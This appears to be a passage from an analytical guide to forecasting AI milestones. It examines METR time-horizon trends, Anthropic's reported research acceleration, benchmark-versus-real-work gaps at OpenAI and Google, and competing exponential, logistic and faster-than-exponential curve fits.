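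The main metric was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. To detect an acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a break and one after it, and compares their slopes. METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

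METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but calls that number very uncertain.

The 1.9 speed-up also depends on the earlier growth rate used as its baseline. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If it was 20% below normal, the speed-up relative to normal was only about 1.5. But on Epoch's public index, the best score had already been growing almost twice as fast since April 2024, so by that measure growth in METR's comparison period was already fast. METR also lists errors in the other direction, such as further automation of research that would speed progress up again.

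Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, and he wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. METR also read the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group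 says*.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi grants that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same, but thinks this argument fails once the internal models are added.

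A forecaster needs to know whether progress jumped once or its rate increased. A single jump worth six months of progress brings every later milestone forward by six months, while a doubling of the rate halves the remaining wait and brings distant milestones forward by years.

If a chart includes unreleased models, all its models should be dated by the same event. Suppose a company finishes training each model four months before releasing it. If the chart dates the older models by release and the newest by the end of training, its last year contains 16 months of progress, and growth over that year looks a third faster than it was.

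### Hardware, running cost and effort

A record can also rise because someone spent more on it. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage proposed tracking several states of the art side by side, each for a different level of resources. In the invented board game, the best program on a desktop computer was rated 2600 and the best on a cluster 2750, a gap equal to three years of progress. Suppose the cluster record then rises by 70 points a year and the desktop record by 50. If the extra 20 points come from ever larger clusters, they will stop when budgets stop growing, while the desktop trend could continue. The same problem occurs in real games. Deep Blue played chess on purpose-built chips, and AlphaGo used far more hardware than earlier Go programs.

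Language models' longer horizons might come from increased spending on each task. Redwood Research tested this with METR's data by dividing the cost of running the AI on the tasks it solved by the cost of paying a person to do them. Across successive leading models, that ratio had not risen at the 50% horizon. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months. This is good evidence that running costs don't explain the trend. But the ratio counts only successful attempts. At a 50% success rate, including failures would roughly double the cost of each success, if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. The cap also excludes what the company spent to train the model.

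METR doesn't hold effort strictly constant either. It chooses each model's supporting software after trials on a small set of tasks, and it checks that the model had a large enough budget of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). This is reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but the choice of software can affect the result. On the same set of old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with METR's former testing software to 6.0 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of this may be noise, because the error ranges are wide. By contrast, the one Epoch metric that showed no speed-up allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests these limits as a possible reason for the difference.

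Data and staff are harder to hold fixed. If a developer trains a model on the kind of task in the test, the model's score may rise more than its general ability. It is also hard to separate what staff contribute from what the AI they use contributes. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person is not the same as speeding up the whole company.

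### The expenditure horizon

One way to compare AI and human effort is to give both the same budget. In July 2026, METR proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more with a smaller budget, and the person achieves more with a larger one. The budget covers experiments as well as the person's wages or the cost of running the AI.

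METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500, so the human gain from spending x dollars is

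gain in % = x / 2,500

and the expenditure horizon is the value of x at which the agent's gain is the same. An agent whose improvements level off at 1% has a horizon of $2,500, however much more it spends.

METR spent over $10,000 on agents and their experiments in six runs that started from a record set in March 2026. At the human rate, $10,000 should buy an improvement of about 4%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when remeasured. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, and that the highest horizon was $3,300. Total human effort on the contest was worth an estimated $250,000. The maintainer judged about 70% of the best models' changes good enough to include.

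The estimate of human cost is uncertain. If a 1% improvement really costs people $5,000, the horizon of an agent that levels off at 1% doubles, but its gain is still 1%, so METR considers the gain more stable than the horizon. The gain also depends on the starting point. Agents find some kinds of improvement and miss others, so an agent that starts where another left off will find less. For the same reason, running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain.

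The runs also left out people working with AI. Anthropic mainly uses AI this way, so AI could speed up its work a lot even if the expenditure horizon is small. METR did not test the newer Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If agents do at least as well as people at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will be undefined. Forecasters who use it should therefore say in advance how they will count that outcome.

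### A baseline to copy

For the one-month time horizon, a complete baseline statement could read:

> The metric is METR's 50% time horizon, Time Horizon 1.1, published in January 2026. The data start on 1 January 2023, because METR measured all later models in the trend on the same tasks. The forecast counts from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which has a time horizon of 320 minutes. A model counts if the public can use it and it set a record among public models, and it is dated by its release. Each model works without human help, using METR's usual software and token limits, with no separate cap on running cost. Training hardware, data and staff may keep growing as they have since 2023. If that growth stops, the forecaster will issue a new forecast and keep the old one on record. The forecaster chose the 2023 start date on [date], before fitting the trend. Starting in 2023 gives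 a forecast of September 2027. Starting in 2019 would give July 2028, and starting in 2024 would give February 2027.

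## Connect the metric to the milestone

Even with a correct trend line, a forecaster can't date a milestone without knowing what value the metric will have when the milestone arrives. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows this value for powerful AI. Their example is perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to project, but nobody can tell from a projected value how well the model will play chess or whether it will be able to kill everyone. Developers have to run the model to find out. New algorithms may also make the graph irrelevant before the metric reaches the necessary value.

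This argument doesn't favor late dates over early ones. How much it weakens a forecast depends on the range of thresholds the forecaster can defend. In the invented board game, raising the threshold by 100 points delayed the date by two years. When a metric grows exponentially, even a wide range may add little uncertainty to the date. Suppose a milestone requires a METR time horizon between one working month and one working year. That 12-fold range is 3.6 doublings, which take about 15 months at 131 days each. The argument is much stronger when nobody can defend any range, or when the ability depends on something the metric doesn't measure.

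### What OpenAI's perplexity record can predict

In November 2026, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that tests the argument on Yudkowsky and Soares's example. It gives the perplexity of OpenAI's base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet trained further for particular uses.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, averages the model's surprise at the tokens that actually came next, in text that it has not seen before:

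log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first actual token, and so on for all N tokens. Lower is better, and zero would mean that the model predicted everything with certainty. If L is the log-perplexity, then e^(−L) is the geometric mean of those probabilities. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal code, and the middle column below converts them on the usual assumption of natural logarithms:

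| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive reasoning in written steps |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but probably transformative |

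A typical probability of 47% gives no reason to expect that models will start solving open problems in mathematics at that level. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. He also doesn't know which abilities will appear in the next range, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. In a response to the graph that thezvi quotes, Yudkowsky likewise said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on its vertical axis.

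Once one company's model has shown an ability, the levels can still help to estimate when another company's model will have it. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's evaluation data, using the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), and reported 0.819, which is close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a few more such scores, a forecaster could estimate when Microsoft will reach 0.76. But no such comparison was available for the first model to reach 0.76.

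Even for a known ability, the perplexity at which it appears can change. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Pachocki likewise lists it as a weakness of the metric that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Better training may therefore produce an ability that once required a better base model, with no drop in perplexity. thezvi also doubts that the much steeper fall in perplexity in 2026 necessarily caused the mathematical results, because many things about the models were improving at once.

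Log-perplexity also has a floor above zero, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects that, as models approach it, smaller reductions in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability. If so, past reductions would be a poor guide to how far perplexity must fall to reach the next threshold.

### Human level in chess and Go

A chess forecaster can look up the world champion's rating and use it as a threshold, but "human level" covers a wide range of ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts beginners at about 800 Elo points and the highest human rating at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Programs reached beginner level by 1957 and passed the top of the human range in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and the best human, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2851. Crossing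 the range took about 49 years, at an average of 43 points a year.

AI Impacts also cites ratings of 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional. At 43 points a year, a program would need about 16 years to get from one to the other. Two people who agree about the trend could still forecast "human-level chess" about 16 years apart if one means an average player and the other means a professional.

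The 49 years depend on weak early data. The 1957 rating comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find Moravec's source. Another chart, also without sources, shows a machine above 1000 points in about 1950. The later ratings come from two different lists, Rybka's from a Swedish list of chess computers and Kasparov's from the human ratings. Because only differences in Elo matter, comparing them assumes that equal ratings on the two lists mean equal strength. If the lists were offset by 100 points, the crossing would move by more than two years at the average rate. A forecaster who counted a match victory instead of a rating would have used 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

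The champion's rating can change while programs approach it. AI Impacts suspects that the human record is higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them. It mentions Carlsen's admiration for AlphaZero, but that program dates from 2017, three years after Carlsen set his record, so it can't have contributed to it. Forecasters should therefore specify whether the threshold is the champion's rating on the day of the forecast or on the day a program passes it.

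Go programs took more than 30 years to get from human beginner to superhuman level, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). They were better than human beginners by 1987 and superhuman in 2017. The start date is uncertain because early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace relies on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and by the contributors to a Go wiki. The first Go program dates from 1968, but Grace doesn't know how well it played.

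The end date also takes some inference. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017, but that doesn't prove it was stronger overall. In October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which is a lead of 363 points by the Elo formula. A lead that size would turn an expected score of 11% against Ke into an even match, so the new version was probably better than Ke if the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against him. This assumes that a lead over another program carries over to games against a person.

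### From benchmark tasks to paid work

Most work has no equivalent of a champion's rating. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the conference version of METR's study, proposed the time horizon partly because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Measuring the horizon in hours seems to make a threshold easier to choose, since everyone knows roughly what a month of work is, but an hour of a benchmark task may not be equivalent to an hour of office work.

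Witkin quotes METR's own list of some of the differences. Automatic scoring leaves less room for value judgments, and few tasks require using a limited resource efficiently. Lee adds that people at work sometimes don't know what needs doing, or disagree afterwards about whether somebody did it well. In METR's newer tests, models did poorly at work that calls for judgment, which suggests that such differences matter.

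In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam tried to measure the gap with data from two AI companies. He estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. He also found that the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very fast progress, overestimated task lengths more than 100-fold compared with the company data.

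Naam estimates the benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the index goes with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Nine hours is more than twice Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of four hours. Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faults in the agents' tools. Without that allowance, the gap at OpenAI would be wider.

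METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because experts work faster than the newcomers it timed. If that explains a full factor of 10, the unexplained gaps are only 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold. Naam also credits *AI 2027* with warning that benchmark times and real ones could differ considerably.

### OpenAI's and Google's own figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), first published in September, used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. The results leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so they may overrepresent work that is easy to judge. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

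The same report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The report defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit human help. Someone who required 80% success without help would have judged the milestone far off.

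In November a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), counted only work that agents finished without human intervention. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These four percentages are enough for a rough fit of METR's success curve. The calculation below treats each group as if all its tasks had the length at its geometric middle, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 for the longer one:

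| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness of the curve, β | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than METR's 131 days. The 80% horizon would take 19 months to double at the rate it grew. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks, but the fitted curve also became shallower, so the length of task they could complete reliably hardly changed.

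The 80% figures are fragile because they are extrapolated far below two hours, where the data begin. They are also sensitive to faulty tasks. If 10% of October's tasks had been impossible for anyone, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would have been 26 minutes instead of 16. Naam's figure of 16 minutes already allows for faulty tasks, so its agreement with the rough fit, which does not, is partly luck.

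The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If researchers moved a tenth of their assignments from the harder kind to the easier one, average success would rise by more than five percentage points without any change in the agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure. A milestone such as "AI does the research" should therefore list the tasks it includes.

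Google has published such data for only one period, so the data can't show whether the gap at Google is growing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people are still involved.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a different measure, used by Anthropic. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, weighted by human working time. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. This percentage can't be converted into a task length, so it isn't evidence for or against Naam's gap.

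### Constant and widening gaps

Suppose the benchmark horizon is always g times the length of real task that an agent can do at the same success rate. The benchmark horizon then has to reach g times the length the milestone requires. If it doubles every d days,

delay = d × log₂ g

With a 33-fold gap, the benchmark horizon has to double about five more times (log₂ 33 ≈ 5). At 131 days per doubling, this delays the milestone by about 22 months, however distant the milestone is. A 41-fold gap adds only about six weeks to that delay. The same formula applies to other errors that multiply every horizon by the same factor. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, which moves a date by about five months.

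In a widening gap, by contrast, the horizon for real work has a longer doubling time than the benchmark horizon, so the delay grows with the distance to the milestone. Take 80% success on tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, as the milestone, and start from Naam's figures for OpenAI in mid-October 2026:

| Assumption | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real work matches the benchmark | 8.8 hours | 131 days | April 2028 |
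| The gap stays at 33-fold | 16 minutes | 131 days | February 2030 |
| The horizon for real work grows half as fast | 16 minutes | 262 days | June 2033 |
| It grows as slowly as in the rough fit | 16 minutes | 577 days | 2041 |

Naam thinks the gap is widening. At 80% success, he writes, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. OpenAI's version of the Epoch index also suggests a widening gap. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By Naam's five-point rule, the 80% benchmark horizon would have grown 3.8-fold between March and October, while the rough fit to OpenAI's tasks shows 1.3-fold growth, so the gap would have nearly tripled in seven months.

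The same calculation gives a much smaller change at 50% success, where the horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew 2.6-fold. If the 50% benchmark horizon also grew 3.8-fold, the gap widened by a factor of only 1.4. A forecaster whose milestone tolerates frequent failures, perhaps because the results are easy to check, has less reason to assume slower growth than one whose milestone requires reliable work.

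OpenAI's data don't show whether the gap is widening, because the company changed its method between the two reports and researchers may have changed what they delegate. The success rates understate progress if researchers gave agents harder or vaguer work as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks suit agents. The data also cover only a few months, which is a short baseline.

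*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for caution about counting doublings. Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam's 9 and 16 minutes fall within the flat stretch. If OpenAI's tasks behave like METR's, the first doubling from 16 minutes should be unusually easy. But then the 80% horizon should also have grown quickly since March, and it grew slowly. This may mean that many short assignments fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as unclear instructions.

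Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who argued that exponential benchmark trends imply a short wait for powerful AI. How well the chart supports that reply depends on whether the gap keeps widening. If the gap stays at 33-fold, the one-month milestone moves from 2028 to 2030, which many people would still call soon, but if it keeps widening, it could add more than a decade.

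OpenAI could answer much of the question by giving March's assignments to October's agents, with the same instructions and tools. Any difference in success would then come from the agents and not from what researchers chose to delegate. Until a company publishes such a comparison, a forecast about real work should give two dates, one if the gap stays constant and one if it widens.

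## Choose the shape of the curve

Most of the dates so far are based on the assumption that a time horizon doubles at regular intervals. Forecasters who agree on the metric, the baseline and the threshold can still disagree about whether the doubling time will stay constant, and this disagreement matters more the further away the threshold is.

The table compares five curve shapes. Each starts at Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, with an initial growth rate of one doubling per 131 days. H is the horizon in hours, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants that the forecaster fits or assumes.

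| Shape | Formula | What it assumes | One-month horizon (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | H = a + b·t | The horizon gains the same number of hours every year | 2041 |
| Exponential | log₂ H = a + b·t | The horizon doubles at regular intervals | September 2027 |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | log₂ H = a + b·t + c·t² | The number of doublings per year changes by a fixed amount each year | April 2027 |
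| Power law in the logarithm | log₂ H = a + b·t^k | Doublings speed up if k is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1 | June 2027 |
| Logistic | H = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/d)) | Growth is almost exponential at first, then flattens towards a ceiling K, with half of K reached at time m | December 2027, or never |

Three of the shapes need an extra assumption. On the quadratic curve, the number of doublings per year rises by one each year. The power law has k = 1.5, with t counted from the start of 2023. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 400 hours, which delays the milestone by only three months, but with a ceiling of 167 hours or less it would never reach the milestone. METR's original study found that an exponential fits its data much better than a straight line in hours, so the serious disagreement is about the four shapes other than the straight line.

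"Faster than exponential" should mean that the doubling time shrinks. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) instead defines superexponential growth by a positive third derivative, which an ordinary exponential also has. Some faster-than-exponential curves reach infinity on a particular date. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first, or 1,310 days, so the horizon would become infinite in June 2029. The last part of such a curve is not credible, but the earlier part may still describe a real speed-up.

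### Why a logistic curve looks exponential at first

Far below its ceiling, the logistic curve in the table follows the exponential K·2^((t − m)/d). At n doublings before the midpoint, the exponential equals K/2^n and the logistic equals K/(1 + 2^n), so the logistic is lower by a fraction of

1 / (1 + 2^n)

The logistic is 3% below the exponential five doublings before the midpoint, 11% below at three doublings and 33% below at one. The same formula gives the logistic's share of its ceiling, so a curve that is 11% below the exponential has also reached 11% of its ceiling.

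METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 47% below the central estimate to 128% above it. A shortfall of 33% from the exponential trend fits easily inside that range, yet a horizon following a logistic curve can only triple from that point before it stops growing. Using many models reduces the error, but an exponential fitted to the early part of a logistic curve will also have a slightly lower growth rate, which hides some of the shortfall. The absence of a visible bend is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling is near, though it is not evidence that one is.

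One doubling time after the midpoint, the exponential is three times as high as the logistic, and after three doubling times it is nine times as high. At 131 days per doubling, three doublings take about 13 months. Anyone who names a midpoint can therefore expect a fairly clear answer about which curve fits better 13 months after it, provided that somebody can still measure the horizon.

### Four shapes that fit METR's data

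Early in 2026, a statistical reanalysis showed how little METR's data reveal about the shape. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* uses an item response model, a standard tool of educational testing since the 1960s. If 200 students take an exam with 50 questions, such a model estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions:

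p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where p is the chance that the model completes the task, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a says how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. METR's own curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. In the reanalysis, average difficulty rises with the logarithm of the human time, but individual tasks can be easier or harder than the average for their length.

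The author then assumed that ability follows one of four shapes over time: linear, quadratic, a power law, or an S-curve with a ceiling. Because ability is on a logarithmic scale of task length, linear growth in ability means that the horizon grows exponentially. The analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every constant, and the forecast dates reflect that uncertainty.

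All four shapes fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, and the accuracy of their stated probabilities was almost identical. These are the dates at which each one reaches two horizons with 50% success:

| Shape of ability | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
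| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Switching from a linear to a quadratic curve brings the one-month horizon forward by 10 months and the 125-year horizon by 31 months. The interval for one shape also doesn't account for the other shapes. The linear forecast's 95% interval for the one-month horizon excludes the quadratic curve's central date.

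The linear date is a year later than the September 2027 date in the first table. The two calculations start from different estimates and may use different definitions of a month. A month of 730 hours, counted around the clock, takes 2.1 more doublings to reach than a month of 167 working hours, which adds about nine months to the forecast.

The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The estimated date hardly moved from the author's initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power law seemed to show that growth is not slower than exponential. But a power law that starts fast cannot flatten later, so this doesn't count against the S-curve, which fits as well. The intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats METR's human times as exact.

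Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original study, replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the shapes probably fit the earlier trend badly. Kwa guessed that a linear curve and a power law slightly faster than linear would fit best over the whole period. Checking the shapes against earlier data is a sensible way to narrow the choice, because a curve that bends strongly in the future usually has to bend in the past as well.

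The author then refitted all four shapes to the old and new data together, and the scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. Including the older models also showed a kink, roughly where the newer data begin, that no single smooth curve fits well. The author didn't test two straight lines joined at the kink, and prefers to forecast from the newer data alone. Older data narrow the choice of shape only if the same process produced the whole series, and the kink is a reason to doubt that.

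The two sides also disagreed about the horizon at 80% success. The reanalysis separates tasks of average difficulty for their length from tasks picked at random. Very hard tasks pull the average success rate down, so the horizon for random tasks was about ten times shorter. The author says this shifts dates by no more than about a year, but for the one-month horizon the shift ranges from 11 months on the quadratic curve to 20 months on the linear one. Kwa doubted the size of the gap. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one. A METR statistician, who had built a similar model and got longer 80% horizons than METR's, suspected that the reanalysis mixed real variation in difficulty with errors in METR's guesses about tasks that no person had finished.

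### The argument for a plateau

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that progress might soon level off. They fitted a single logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 record-setting models in METR's older data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, which was already in the past. METR had also tried a logistic curve, but had put the midpoint far in the future.

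The fitting method may explain much of this difference. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. A 20% error is 30 minutes for a model with a 150-minute horizon but 12 seconds for one with a one-minute horizon, so the newest few models almost entirely determine the curve. On this measure, the logistic had a typical error of about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors. They also tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

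They also built a second model, in which overall ability is the product of two technologies:

H = g₁ × base × (1 + g₂ × reasoning)

The base term covers what a language model can do without extended reasoning, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason at length. Each follows its own logistic curve, with a fitted midpoint of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability grew until more scaling became too expensive, and then reasoning kept the total growing. Continuing the trend would take another breakthrough of similar size.

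A theorem in the paper shows that a run of separate advances can look like one exponential. It multiplies together several logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Before the first midpoint, all the curves are growing and their product grows exponentially. As each curve levels off, the growth rate drops, and after the last midpoint the product is nearly flat. The growth rate never rises in the theorem, but METR measured faster doubling from 2024. The fitted model accounts for the faster doubling by adding reasoning only to the models that have it.

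Later measurements are strong evidence against the single logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint with a horizon of 137 minutes on the older tasks, and given the reported fit error, the curve was at most about 20 minutes above that. The ceiling must therefore have been below about 5¼ hours. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on METR's revised tasks, and the same increase would put the ceiling at about eight hours.

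METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in the month the paper appeared. That estimate alone didn't establish that the model had passed the rescaled ceiling, because the range Lee reported for it started at 5 hours. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours, twice the ceiling.

The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, and by then METR's tasks could no longer measure the leading models reliably. The success rates of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks rose strongly from March to October, but without monthly figures nobody can tell whether the rise slowed after July.

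The claim about base ability has done worse. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) bases his conclusion on OpenAI's records, which show that its base models' ability to predict text improved sharply in 2026. Someone who still favors the two-part model could fairly call this the next breakthrough, since Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if there wasn't one. But then the model gives no date until somebody forecasts when breakthroughs will arrive. The paper by Ge and colleagues is best read as they intended, as a demonstration that a good exponential fit doesn't rule out a plateau.

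### The argument for a faster curve

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects progress to speed up because AI increasingly does the work of improving AI. A simple equation shows how such feedback changes the curve. Let y be the number of doublings since the start, b the initial number of doublings per year, and f the fraction by which each doubling raises the pace of research:

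dy/dt = b(1 + f·y), so y = (e^(b·f·t) − 1)/f

Without feedback, y grows linearly and the horizon grows exponentially, whereas with feedback y itself grows exponentially. If each doubling adds 10% of the starting speed to the pace of research, the five doublings to a one-month horizon take about four months less than they would at a constant 131 days each, and reaching a horizon of 125 working years takes 26 months less. The size of f therefore matters a lot, but nobody can measure it directly.

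The tasks themselves are another reason the curve could be faster. Todd reports a common view that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. If so, each doubling of task length requires less new skill than the one before, and the time horizon would curve upwards even if the pace of research stayed the same.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Futures Project now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" much earlier than before. The term means roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if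 nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI would be able to automate all white-collar work.

The main cause of the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the date in several ways:

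| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line, measured as "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up that each point on a capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
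| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Only the last row models how further automation would change the pace, and it gives the earliest date. The simpler methods still point to 2027 or 2028, so much of the group's shift comes from the recent rate of progress rather than this feedback. The dates also overstate the amount of independent evidence, because several of the methods rely on Anthropic's figures or on METR's interpretation of them.

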